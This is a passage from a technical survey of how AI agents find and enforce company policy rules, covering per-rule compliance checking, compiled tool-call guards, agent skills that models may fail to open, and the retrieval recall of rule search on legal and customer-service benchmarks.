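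A developer can also split this work into one call per rule. The best evidence on whether that helps comes from a similar task, in which a model grades a piece of work against a list of criteria. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), GPT-4o's judgements got worse on every measure when it judged all the criteria in one pass. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) also found that scoring criteria separately worked better but cost more. Joint scoring may do worse partly because of the halo effect, in which the verdict on one criterion influences the next. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, note that separate judging multiplies the number of requests by the number of criteria but raises the cost far less.

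They also tested a decision model, Jev, which could make a cheap trigger-checker. A decision model is a classifier that takes a list of questions about a text and returns a probability for each permitted answer, without generating any text. Jev made about 5,000 judgements in 29 seconds for six cents. Three language models, judging one criterion at a time, cost 29 to 325 times as much. On yes-or-no criteria, which most resemble triggers, Jev was right 77–81% of the time and the language models 70–80%. These criteria concerned chemistry answers and medical chatbot replies, so accuracy on a company's triggers could be quite different. A language model would also be little use for double-checking Jev, because on the errors Jev was most confident about, 96% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer.

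### Checking every rule separately

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) applies the one-call-per-rule approach at Erste Bank, an Austrian bank. The system checks company loan applications, which bank staff prepare, against a 50-page lending policy with 90 numbered paragraphs. It uses Claude Opus 4.8 for all the reading, in two stages.

The first stage turns the policy into a list of rules, and the bank repeats it only when the policy changes. The model goes through the policy one paragraph at a time and drops those that contain no concrete requirement about the content of a loan application, such as definitions and approval procedures. For each remaining paragraph, it searches at least one sample application for the kind of information the requirement concerns, and drops the paragraph if it finds none. Voboril added this second step because the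 model could not always determine from the policy alone whether a requirement was relevant.

While working on a paragraph, the model can use tools to read any other paragraph, look up the thresholds for Austria, and consult a list of 16 "policy exceptions", which are permitted deviations that staff must flag. It saves each rule as a record with separate fields for the condition, the requirement, any exceptions and the background needed to understand it. This solves much of the splitting problem, because the model can follow a cross-reference once and store what it finds with the rule. Some of its links between rules and policy exceptions came from such indirect references.

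In each of five runs, the model extracted 34 to 36 rules. Of the 37 distinct rules, 33 appeared in every run, including all 16 that an expert considered critical. Extraction went much worse in *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025), which asked models to find the security rules in the design documents of two company applications. The best model found 53.3% of the rules that engineers had identified for one application and 19.4% for the other. The models were older, but the material was also harder, because the rules were scattered through technical documents instead of set out in numbered paragraphs that a model can take one by one.

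In the second stage, the model receives one rule and one complete loan application and returns a verdict with its reasons. Voboril used 36 rules and 11 real applications, which makes 396 separate checks:

| Verdict | Checks |
| --- | --- |
| Compliant, or the rule doesn't apply | 290 |
| Policy exception | 41 |
| Non-compliant | 38 |
| Missing information | 25 |
| Needs manual review | 2 |

The checker flagged 11 of the 13 known policy exceptions in the 11 applications. In one of the two failures, the model recognised the exception but marked the rule as compliant because the application already mentioned it. That failure has more to do with how the verdict was defined than with how the rule was selected. In the other, the application lacked the required covenants, which are promises a borrower makes to the bank, such as keeping its debts below a certain level. The end of the document listed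 covenants from an earlier loan, and the model could not determine which loan they belonged to.

The checker also found problems that the bank's reviewers had overlooked, including missing collateral. It raised false alarms too, but an expert reviewed only selected findings, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. Voboril judged that the system tends to flag too much, but considered this better than missing violations. "Compliant" also covers rules that don't apply, so the results don't separately measure how well the model judged the triggers.

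Exhaustive checking does not rank the rules, so a rule can't be left out because another looks more similar to the document. But if the filter wrongly drops a paragraph, that rule is missing from every later check. Each application takes 36 model calls, and each call includes the whole document. That is practical for a company loan, but a chat assistant would have to repeat the calls at every turn. Separate calls also make it harder to see how rules affect one another, and checks of related rules sometimes flagged the same problem more than once.

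### Code that runs before a tool call

Many rules in a customer-service policy concern a particular action, such as cancelling a booking. To take that action the agent has to make a tool call, which software can detect before the action happens. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) use this to select rules without a search. Language models compile the policy in advance into small programs called ToolGuards, one for each tool that needs one.

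A model lists the policy rules that govern each tool. For cancelling a reservation in τ-bench's simulated airline, the list includes the 24-hour limit, the insurance requirement for cheaper tickets and the need for the customer's explicit confirmation. The model splits compound rules into single conditions and writes examples of requests that comply with each rule or violate it. It sets aside any rule that can't be checked with the available information. A model then writes code for each remaining rule, using the examples as tests, and revises it until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts. A human expert can review the rules and examples before the code is written.

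When the agent tries to use a tool, the guard runs first. It receives the details of the call and the conversation so far, and it can read the company's data but not change it. If every condition holds, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the agent gets an explanation of the rule it was about to break and has to revise its plan. The rules to check are selected mainly by the tool's name, and the guard supplies a rule's text only when the agent is about to break that rule.

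Compilation loses accuracy at each stage. With GPT-4o, the lists of rules covered 77% of the policy passages that human annotators had assigned to the tools. Guards that GPT-4.1 wrote from those lists passed 75% of the hand-written tests, compared with 82% when it worked from the annotators' lists. On 22 airline tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, the guards still raised pass^1 from 0.450 to 0.685 and pass^10 from 0.227 to 0.500. Showing the agent the whole policy again before each action raised pass^10 only to 0.273. These tasks favour the guards, though, because blocking too much barely lowers the score when most requests should be refused.

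#### Which rules developers can compile

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) went through the policies for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant sentence by sentence. They judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 security and safety requirements, or 74%. The share was 82% for the airline policy and 60% for the medical policy, which a language model had written for the study. All but five of the 93 needed only simple measures, such as checking that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it.

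The requirements that resisted compilation were of four kinds:

- rules about manner, such as staying neutral
- bans on making things up
- procedures that prescribe an order for the conversation
- rules that depend on common sense

An example of the last kind is the airline's rule "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it". Code can block the compensation tool, but someone has to decide what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues point out that a developer could instead block the tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That rule is easy to compile, but it would block compensation for many customers who had asked clearly.

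Even a rule that can be compiled may depend on a fact stated only in natural language. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translates the same benchmark's policies into a logic language. For the shop's rules, the software can look up an order's status in the system. The airline's rules depend on the customer's reason for cancelling, which the software has to extract from the conversation. If it extracts the wrong reason, the decision can be wrong even when the logic is correct.

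Checking rules about sequence requires a record of earlier events. *ActPlane* (2026) tested 38 rules for coding agents, 18 of which spanned several events, such as a rule to run the tests before committing code. Checking tool calls one at a time caught 34–40% of violations overall, while a system that tracked the session caught 77.2%. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) keep such a record for customer-service agents in *LEANGUARD*. Their policy language can require that an event happened earlier, or that a condition has held ever since. They wrote 45 rules for 43 tools and proved that the program enforces those rules exactly as written.

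Agents made no forbidden calls with the rules in force and at least 33 without them. But Sankar and colleagues compiled only the part of the policy that tools can enforce. When a language model judged the conversations against the full policy, it still found a violation in 6.5% of them, down from 9.7%. The judge makes mistakes, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they suggest that the guards leave much of the policy unenforced.

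A guard also can't detect omissions. If the policy requires the agent to cancel a card and the agent does nothing, there is no tool call to check. Zwerdling and colleagues list this as one of their method's limitations.

#### Faults in the compiled rules

Compiled rules can fail in ways that a human reader of the policy would not. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found that one model had turned "authenticate the user first" into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could have got past that point. Similar structural faults appeared in 37% of the rules the model proposed for the airline policy and 13% of those for the shop policy. Simple automatic checks could find these faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools, then repair or reject the rule.

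Other faults appear only in use. A telecom policy required checking that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time anyone should send one. The rule passed all the structural checks, but Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations through it. It would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. Anyone who builds guards and has past transcripts can run the same test with almost no extra work.

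Once compiled, a guard takes far less time to run than a model. A decision took about three microseconds in NOMOS. When a language model instead read the conversation before every action that would change data, the average run took 74% longer, with no significant difference in task success.

Hong and colleagues suggest that deleting the compiled rules from the prompt might help the model follow the remaining rules, but they kept the full policy in the prompt in all their experiments. Their results therefore support using guards alongside the full policy, but don't show how well guards would work in place of it. Without the policy text, an agent would learn many rules only when a guard stopped it from breaking them.

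*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a less strict way to tie a rule to a tool, in which policies add guidance to the tool's description so that the model reads the two together. This works for rules that can't be compiled, but the model can again ignore them.

### When the check runs

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a trip. Under the τ-bench policy, the agent can't help if the customer has already flown any part of it, but the customer doesn't mention this in the first message. A selector that checks which rules apply at this point would pick the rules on refund deadlines and insurance, and leave out the rule on flown trips because nothing yet suggests it applies. The agent then looks up the reservation and finds that the outbound flight left yesterday. The rule now applies, but if the selector doesn't run again, the agent may cancel a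 half-used ticket.

| When the selector runs | What it has seen | Does it catch the rule on flown trips? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once, at the start | The first message | No |
| At each customer message | Everything up to that message | Not if the agent looks up the booking and cancels it in the same turn |
| After each tool result | The reservation record | Yes, before the agent cancels or replies |
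| Just before the cancellation call | The record and the exact call | Yes, if someone has tied the rule to that tool |

A similarity search at the start might happen to return the rule anyway, because its text is about cancelling trips. But the search would miss a rule whose wording has nothing in common with the request, like the 48-hour wait in the lost-wallet case.

Parlant deals with this by running the guideline proposer again when a tool returns something new. In Karov and colleagues' example, a location lookup places the customer in Europe, which activates a guideline to use metric units. *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system for scheduling speakers, selects policies again at each planning step, and DynaRule does so while the model is still reasoning. Every extra check takes time, so frequent checking suits a fast selector better than one that makes dozens of model calls. Voboril's checker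 can run just once because a finished loan application already contains most of the facts it needs.

If a guard checks the rules only at the tool call, the agent may have already told the customer that the cancellation is no problem. The guard can stop the cancellation but can't undo the promise. Rules about what the agent says need a check before the reply, usually by a model. Kholkar and Ahuja built such checks from prompts, and GPT-4o judged the agents' outputs correctly about 70% of the time.

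A rule can also stop applying when the facts change. A passage retrieved early in the conversation normally stays in the transcript, and the model may keep following it after the customer has changed the request. Parlant chooses the active guidelines again for each reply, so it can drop a guideline whose condition no longer holds.

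## Leaving the model to decide when to look up a rule

Many coding agents leave rule lookup to the acting model, instead of using a separate selector that checks the rules regardless of what the acting model decides. The model's context holds a list of short descriptions, and the model decides as it works whether to open the full text that one of them describes. The usual format for this is the agent skill, introduced by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

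A skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md and sometimes scripts and reference documents. The file starts with a name and a short description, followed by the full instructions. Anthropic explains that the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt at startup. If the model judges from these that a skill is relevant, it opens the file, which adds the instructions to the context. The software that runs the agent, called the harness, also has some influence. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *SkillBuffBench* that it determines which folders to scan, how to present the descriptions and how many of them fit.

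Suppose the simulated bank kept its card policies this way. The 48-hour wait for a replacement card would be inside a skill with a description such as "Procedures for replacing debit cards", and the agent would have to decide whether it needed the skill before reading the rule. If it judges that it can order a card without the skill, it has no reason to open the file, and the rule about the wait never enters its context.

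The model therefore relies on the description to decide whether to open a rule, and a badly written description can make a good rule useless. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla et al., 2026) points out that editing the instructions cannot change the decision to open them. It also cites a finding that 26.4% of skills sampled from public GitHub repositories had no description an agent could use to choose them.

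### An index that is always in context

In January 2026 Vercel, the company that makes the web framework Next.js, tested whether coding agents would open a skill when they needed it. The tasks used functions from version 16 of the framework, which were missing from the models' training data. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* gives these results:

| What the agent had | Tasks passed |
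| --- | --- |
| No documentation | 53% |
| A skill containing the documentation | 53% |
| The same skill, and an instruction to use it | 79% |
| An 8 KB index of the documentation, always in context | 100% |

In 56% of cases the agent never opened the skill, and having it available did not change the pass rate. Telling the agent to use the skill raised the opening rate to over 95%, but the results depended on the wording. When Vercel told the agent that it must invoke the skill, the agent read the documentation first and, in one test, wrote the right page but missed a necessary change to the project's configuration. When Vercel told it to explore the project first and then open the skill, it got both the page and the configuration right.

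The index was part of AGENTS.md, a file that the harness puts in context for every session. The index listed the documentation's folders and file names, but none of the content. The agent still had to open files on demand, so the winning arm also used retrieval, with the acting model choosing what to read. It added a much more detailed list and a standing instruction to rely on the documentation over what the model remembered from training.

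Vercel attributes the gain mainly to the index removing the decision about whether to look anything up, but this can explain only part of it. In the third arm, the agent opened the skill at least 95% of the time and still failed 21% of the tasks, so unopened skills explain at most about five of those 21 percentage points. The rest must come from something else, perhaps the order in which the agent read things or the finer detail of the list.

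Vercel doesn't give the number of tasks, but all the pass rates it reports would fit a suite of 19, in which case the gap between 79% and 100% is four tasks. Vercel also has an interest in the result, since it makes the framework and distributes a command that installs the index, although it says it had expected skills to win. The test measured knowledge of a framework and didn't check whether the agents obeyed a rule they would otherwise have broken.

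Wix's *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals* reports a smaller difference. Wix, the website-builder company, gave agents either skills or documentation it had improved after earlier failures. On tasks that extended a Wix app, agents completed 85% with the improved documentation and 78% with skills. On tasks that called Wix's web services, they completed 80% with each. These figures call for some caution because the agents judged their own success and the team that ran the test writes the documentation.

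Wix didn't report how often agents opened the skills, so this test gives little evidence of whether an agent will open one when it should. It does show what can happen when a skill is slightly wrong. One skill told agents to build a widget with a library that the project wasn't set up for. The agent built it, hit the mismatch and started again, using 94% more tokens than it did with the documentation. Accurate skills saved 30–50% of the tokens. Different teams at Wix had written the skills from the documentation and then maintained them separately. A company that summarises its policy into skills would have the same problem keeping them accurate whenever the policy changed.

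### From forced loading to open search

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, measured how much of a skill's benefit is lost at each step between having it and using it. They took 84 tasks from *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark in which each task comes with hand-picked ("curated") skills and a program that checks the result. They then collected 34,198 skills from public repositories. Three models attempted each task three times in each setting. Two of them scored as follows:

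| Setting | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curated skills, agent told to load them all | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Curated skills, agent chooses which to load | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| Curated skills mixed with similar ones, five in all | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Agent searches the whole collection, with the curated skills in it | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| The same search, with the curated skills removed | 38.4% | 19.7% |
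| No skills | 35.4% | 20.5% |

At best, the skills raised Claude's score by 20 points. This gain fell by 4.2 points when Claude chose which skills to load, and by another 7.7 when similar skills were added to the list as distractors. About 60% of the benefit was therefore lost even though the right skills were still available, in a list of only five. Claude loaded all the curated skills in 49% of runs without the distractors and in 31% with them.

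Claude's score fell by only another 3.4 points when it had to search, although its top five results included just 65.5% of the curated skills when it wrote and revised its own queries. A single embedding search with the task description as the query found 47.0%.

When free to choose, the third model, Kimi K2.5, loaded at least one skill in 86% of runs, compared with 62% for Claude. Skills helped Kimi, which passed 21.8% of the time without any and 38.9% when it chose which to load. Telling it to load every skill did not raise the pass rate further (38.5%). Each model ran in a different harness, so Kimi's high loading rate may come from its harness rather than the model itself.

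When Liu, Ji and colleagues removed the curated skills, Kimi fell to 19.8% and Qwen to 19.7%, both below their scores with no skills. The team concludes that irrelevant skills can mislead weaker models. That may be true, but these numbers are weak evidence for it, because each setting had 252 runs and the gaps come to about five runs for Kimi and two for Qwen. Qwen also gained two points when the team added distractors to its list, which is presumably chance.

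The team recovered some of the loss by letting the agent attempt the task first and then rewrite the skills it had found to suit it. With the curated skills in the collection, this raised Claude's score from 40.1% to 48.2% but lowered Kimi's from 33.5% to 26.7%. A company seems unlikely to use this method for binding rules, because an agent can't make a trial run of a customer's refund, and a rule the agent has rewritten may no longer be the company's rule.

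### Why agents stop opening skills

In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) used the same benchmark to test longer lists of skills. They kept the tasks and the right skills fixed and added as many as 1,000 irrelevant skills. For three open-weight models, the share of the right skills that agents opened fell from 73.6% to 27.4%, and the share of runs in which they opened none rose from 9.3% to 51.6%. Agents rarely opened a wrong skill instead.

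When their only job was to choose from the same long list, the models still picked out 73.9% of the right skills. They had trouble choosing when they also had to read files, plan commands and solve the task.

On ten of the tasks, the team tried two changes to the 1,000-skill setting, where agents opened 18.6% of the right skills. Telling the agent to consider skills before starting raised this share to 44.6%, though one model still wrote that it would load three skills and opened only the first. Replacing the irrelevant entries with placeholders of about the same length raised the share to 63.9%, so the length of the list alone did not cause the low rate. But the right skills were then the only readable entries and very easy to choose, so this test can't show exactly how the other descriptions interfere.

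Liu, Chen and Zhang suggest that, during a task, each skill description acts as a conditional instruction to open a file if a certain situation comes up. If so, a list of 1,000 skills gives the model 1,000 triggers to watch for while it works. This is the same problem as with dormant rules, because skills shorten the text of each rule without reducing the number of triggers.

An always-present index has the same weakness. At 20 tokens per line, an index of the simulated bank's 698 documents would take about 14,000 tokens instead of 195,000, but the model would still have 698 entries to consider at each decision. Vercel's index also had many entries, but all the entries and tasks concerned the same framework.

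Choosing skills before the task began helped. When a model selected up to five skills and the agent saw only those, the agent opened 62.0% of the right skills in the 1,000-skill setting. This approach also used less than a third of the tokens. However, the model chose only once, so the agent's list could lack a skill that became relevant halfway through the task.

### Newer models

The strongest models released later in 2026 open skills much more reliably. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 177 tasks with 79 real skills. Its scoring is closer to rule compliance than that of the other benchmarks because it separately measures whether the agent opened the right skill, how many of the prescribed steps it carried out, and how many of the skill's prohibitions it respected.

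In Anthropic's Claude Code harness, GPT-5.5 opened the right skill in 97.2% of runs, Claude Opus 4.7 in 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 94.0%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 each opened it in only 32.4%. In OpenAI's Codex harness, those last two models opened it in 65.0% and 70.6% of runs, so a rate measured in one harness may not hold in another. The harness made less difference in *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), where agents looked for security flaws in blockchain programs. GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 audits, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened none in the same harness and almost none in others.

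Even 97% may be too low when one case needs several rules from separate skills. If an agent opens each needed skill 97% of the time, and the decisions are independent, it opens all of nine, the usual number of rules in a RuleTrek case, about 76% of the time. Han and colleagues also found that opening rates dropped when they installed ten skills instead of one, especially for weaker models, but changed little between ten and thirty. As in the longer lists, the agent opened nothing in most of the failed runs.

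Even the best models carried out only about 64% of the prescribed steps in runs where they opened the skill. The test was hard because the team kept only requirements that a strong model wouldn't meet without reading the skill. When the team put a skill's full text in the initial instructions, agents used the skill more often, but they followed it about as well as when they opened it themselves. This is mildly encouraging for retrieval, because a rule that arrives late seems to work as well as one that was there from the start.

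Models can also make the opposite mistake and open a skill they don't need. Han and colleagues gave six models 53 tasks that resembled a skill's topic but didn't require its procedure. The models that scored best on ordinary tasks tended to open the unneeded skill more often. Pushing an agent to open more rules could therefore lead it to open more that don't apply.

Lee and colleagues have registered a plan for 20,400 trials with Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Dong, Wei and colleagues are running tests that include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Neither team had published results for these newest models by November 2026.

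### When the wrong skill works

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found only a loose connection between choosing the right skill and completing the task. Agents were given pools of 5 to 100 skills that always included the right ones. As the pools grew, the right skills fell from 29.6% to 3.3% of those the agents used, but task success hardly changed, going from 36.4% to 39.3%.

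This looks like the reverse of what Liu, Chen and Zhang found, since their agents opened too few skills and Jiang's opened too many. Both teams tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on tasks from SkillsBench. The difference may come from how the agents reached the skills. Jiang's team placed the skills in the agent's working environment, where the agent could look through several, and counted each one it accessed.

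Agents with the right skill could still fail, because they also had to apply it. In a separate experiment on three benchmarks, agents misapplied or ignored the skill's guidance in 10.0% of the runs that had one. A related skill could also help, even if it was the wrong one. In pools of five, agents succeeded 41.7% of the time when the other skills resembled the right one and 31.8% when they were random. This advantage disappeared in pools of 100, so the evidence that related skills help is thin, but the idea is plausible. Jiang and colleagues found that skills mostly help by giving the agent a workable procedure, such as which setup steps to run and what to check, and only occasionally by supplying a missing fact. Much of a procedure can carry over to a similar task.

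Related skills can also do harm. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 125 cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 failed a task with a particular skill but passed it with no skill or a similar one. In 86 of these cases, the agent got a required part of the work wrong or left it out, usually after following a skill that looked relevant.

A near match is more dangerous for rules than for procedures. An airline's agent that opens the baggage rule for the wrong membership tier gets a specific but wrong number, and finding a rule on the right topic doesn't make the answer partly correct.

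### Rules that leave no trace when the agent misses them

An agent decides whether to open a file in the same way whether the file contains a coding procedure or a refund rule. It sees only a description beforehand, similar entries make it harder to choose, and when it fails, it typically opens nothing. Agents will therefore probably miss rules stored as skills for the same reasons they miss coding procedures.

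Skipping a lookup has different consequences in coding tasks, because they provide feedback. If an agent uses a Next.js function that no longer exists, the build may fail, and the error message gives the agent a reason to check the documentation. When an agent orders a replacement card 47 hours too early, however, the order goes through and the customer is pleased, so the agent has no reason to suspect that a rule existed.

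Even in coding, a model can fail to open the skills it needs with little effect on its results. On a subset of 37 tasks, Liu, Chen and Zhang found that Claude Opus 4.6 opened 81.3% of the right skills when no irrelevant ones were installed and 30.9% when 1,000 were. The share of tasks it solved in at least one of three runs fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. A strong model can often work out a procedure that it hasn't read, but it has no way to work out that this particular bank requires 48 hours. If the check covers only whether the customer got a card, a run that breaks the bank's rule would still count as a success.

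It is especially hard to tell from results whether an agent has read a prohibition, because agents usually comply with prohibitions by accident. Han and colleagues' published averages imply that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in Claude Code, carried out roughly 35% of the prescribed steps in runs where it never opened the skill and 59% in runs where it did. It obeyed over 60% and 70% of prohibitions, respectively. The comparison is rough because the two groups of runs cover different tasks, and GLM-5.1 showed no gain on prohibitions. Still, the figures suggest that an agent that has never seen a prohibition will behave much of the time like one that has. To tell the two apart, a developer has to log whether the agent opened the rule and test the agent on cases where the forbidden action is the obvious choice.

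## How often the right rule is found and what selection errors cost

A log can show that an agent searched for a rule, but the search may still have returned the wrong one. How often this happens depends heavily on whether the case and the rule share any words. A search can find every rule a case needs when they do, but it can miss more than nine in ten of the needed rules when they don't.

### Why rules are harder to find than facts

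Section 148 of the Indian Penal Code, one of the examples in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), punishes rioters who carry a deadly weapon or any object likely to kill when used to attack. A report of a riot would instead mention a cricket bat or an iron rod. Abstract wording lets one section cover even objects nobody has thought of yet, but it gives a search few words to match. Non-lawyers also leave out facts that a rule depends on, as *LegalMALR* (2026) notes about legal questions from the Chinese public.

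Facts are easier to find than rules because the passage that answers a factual question usually repeats much of its wording. In *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) scored the overlap in words between each question and the passage needed to answer it, from 0 for no shared words to 1 for the same words in the same proportions. The average was 0.27 for Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions that people typed into a search engine, and 0.07 and 0.09 for two legal tests that Zheng's team built.

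The first legal test uses questions from American bar exams, each describing an invented dispute. The search has to find the passage that explains the relevant rule among about 857,000 passages, mostly from court decisions. The second test uses yes-or-no questions about housing law, and each search covers one state's statutes. The embedding model in these results, E5-large-v2, is small by current standards.

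| Test | Word overlap | Recall@10, BM25 | Recall@10, embedding search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bar exam disputes | 0.07 | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| Housing statutes, share of questions with all of them found | 0.09 | 18.3% | 24.4% |
| Housing statutes, share of questions with at least one found | 0.09 | 40.8% | 50.6% |
| Natural Questions | 0.27 | 40.4% | 68.7% |

GPT-3.5 named the legal issues in each of the bar exam disputes and suggested rules that might govern it. Adding this text to the query more than doubled recall@10 for both search methods, raising it by 6.3 points for BM25 and 8.9 points for the embedding search. A model can therefore translate some of the language of the case into the language of the rule before the search begins. Rewording the disputes in simpler language didn't help.

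### Matching cases to statutes

Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBam*, set a harder test with 81 German public-law exam cases. The facts of a case mention four provisions on average, while the sample solution cites 52. A language model first rewrote each case as three to five legal questions, and the software then searched 113,362 provisions of federal and Bavarian law using both keywords and embeddings.

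With ten results per case, this search found 3.5% of the provisions that the solutions cite. The low figure is partly due to the limit on results, since ten results can include at most about 19% of 52 provisions. With 50 results, the search still found only 8.5%.

Asking a model to name the relevant provisions from memory and then looking them up by number worked better than search, with a recall of 9.0% with a budget of ten. But this method did worse than search on Bavarian law, which models presumably know less well than federal law. It would likely do even worse on a company's private policy, which the model has probably never seen.

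Zubaer and colleagues conclude that statutes are the wrong kind of text to search with the facts of a case. Legal concepts of the kind a case raises appeared in 0.39% of statute passages but in 38.5% of court decisions. Their best set-up therefore searched short summaries of court decisions and followed the citations to the statutes. Together with the provisions named from memory, this raised recall to 23.9% with 50 results. A company could try something similar by indexing resolved customer cases with the rules that settled them, then matching new complaints to those cases.

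Search does much better when the query is worded like the law. For an annual legal search competition, Ngo, Le and colleagues (*NOWJ@COLIEE 2026*, 2026) looked for the articles of the Japanese Civil Code needed to judge whether a legal statement was true. An embedding search that returned 20 articles found every one needed. Zheng's team had found about as much word overlap in this task as in Natural Questions.

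Customers don't write in the formal language of legal rules. *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap* (2026) pairs formal and plain wordings of the same need, which should both lead to the same public benefits rule, and reports a gap between them. It leaves open whether embedding search would close that gap.

### Finding the governing rule on τ-bench

In *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead*, Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) ran the test closest to customer service. They took recorded conversations from τ-bench's airline and retail domains and stopped each one just before the agent acted. The selector had to find the rule that determined whether the action should go ahead, wait for more checks or be refused.

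The search covered short statements that the benchmark's designers had attached to individual tasks, 122 for the airline and 51 for the shop. Some are rules, such as "Agent should not offer compensation unless the user asks", and others are facts about a particular booking. The search didn't cover the company's policy document, and a real policy document could be easier or harder to search.

The governing rule ranked first in 7% of 85 airline cases. A second test used what the customer had said before the action as the query. Four selectors reached a recall@5 of 0.18–0.24 for the airline and 0.55–0.60 for the shop. One of them, a reranker that scored every statement in the pool, did no better than the others, at 0.18 and 0.57. Adding terms to the query and combining keyword with embedding search raised the airline figure to 0.38 but lowered the shop figure to 0.47.

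In both domains, the governing rule typically ranked about a tenth of the way down the list, around 12th out of 122 for the airline and fifth out of 51 for the shop. A cut-off at five therefore suits the shop but misses most of the airline's rules. The shop looks much easier largely because its list is shorter, so a recall figure means little without the length of the list.

Recall also depended on the correct decision. These figures are for one embedding model on the 85 airline cases:

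| Correct decision | Cases | Recall@5 | Median rank of the governing rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow | 24 | 0.00 | 40th of 122 |
| Verify first | 43 | 0.05 | 48th |
| Refuse | 18 | 0.50 | 7th |

Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein suggest that prohibitions are easier to find because their language is more distinctive. If the pattern holds elsewhere, retrieval will do more to prevent violations than needless refusals. But the selector still missed half the prohibitions, and the 0.50 comes from nine cases out of 18.

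The study also shows how a test can overstate a selector's performance. When the query included the notes that task designers had written about each customer, recall rose to as much as 0.58 for the airline and 0.78 for the shop. The team set these results aside because the designers knew the right outcome when they wrote the notes, and some of the policy had leaked into them. Anyone who writes test cases while consulting the rule-set runs the same risk.

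### When the wrong text works almost as well

To test whether recall this low leads to poor decisions based on the retrieved text, the team trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to choose whether to allow an action, verify first or refuse. Its input was a summary of about 185 tokens containing the customer's request, the facts found so far, the type of action and the governing rule. At test time, the team changed only the line with the rule.

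The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three decisions. Each F1 combines how often the model was right when it chose that decision with how often it chose that decision when it should have. Because each decision counts equally, a model that always gives the same answer scores badly.

| Text on the rule line | Macro-F1 | Difference from the governing rule | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
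| Governing rule | 0.604 | – | – |
| Top search result | 0.580 | −0.024 | −0.233 to +0.207 |
| Random other statement | 0.315 | −0.288 | −0.543 to −0.017 |
| Nothing | 0.206 | −0.398 | −0.647 to −0.096 |

The top search result was the governing rule only 7% of the time, but the model did almost as well with the top result as with the governing rule. An earlier estimate, made with a simpler classifier, suggested that the summary would reliably beat the raw transcript only if the exact rule was present at least 75% of the time.

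The interval is wide because the 85 cases come from only 15 tasks. Cases from the same task share a rule and much of the situation, so they are far from independent, and the team allowed for this by resampling whole tasks. The interval runs from a loss of 0.23 to a gain of 0.21 from using the search result, so the data can't rule out a loss well above the 0.05 that the team had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The search result was still better than a random statement, by 0.265, and better than no statement, by 0.374.

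One person then reviewed the 79 search results that weren't the governing rule. Of these, 59 didn't apply as rules, ten were partly relevant and ten were enough to reach the right decision, so the search rarely found an equivalent rule. The last ten all came from two tasks, and the reviewer knew the correct decision when judging them. Many of the 59 were facts about bookings, which may have helped by giving the model more information about the kind of case it was handling.

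Some of the search results' advantage over the random statements may also come from length, since the search results averaged 21 tokens and the random statements ten. Length can't explain all the differences in score, because the governing rules were also about ten tokens long and did far better than the random statements. The score with no rule is probably too low, because the model had always seen a rule in training and mostly answered "verify" without one.

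The result also depends on how the model was trained. Replacing the governing rule with the search result lowered one undertrained version's score by 0.16. The most heavily trained version scored highest with the governing rule, at 0.63, and fell by 0.15 with the search result. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.467 with the governing rule and 0.450 or 0.526 with search results, depending on the selector.

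Exact-match recall can mislead because it gives no credit for any rule except the designated one, and because the answer key may be incomplete. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested a system that finds provisions of unemployment law in the 50 US states, and measured its accuracy at 83% against a list from the US Department of Labor. When the researchers checked the system's apparent false matches, they found that many were valid provisions the department had left out, and the corrected accuracy was 92%.

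Higher recall doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In the German exam cases, the best search set-ups found nearly three times as many of the cited provisions as the weakest, but search raised no model's essay score by more than 4.1 points out of 100. Supplying 91% of the cited provisions added only two to six points.

A developer should therefore test the selector together with the model that uses its results. Recall still matters. Qwen had only three possible answers, and text on roughly the right topic may be enough to choose between them, but an agent that has to enforce a 48-hour wait needs the rule that contains the number.

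### What each kind of error costs

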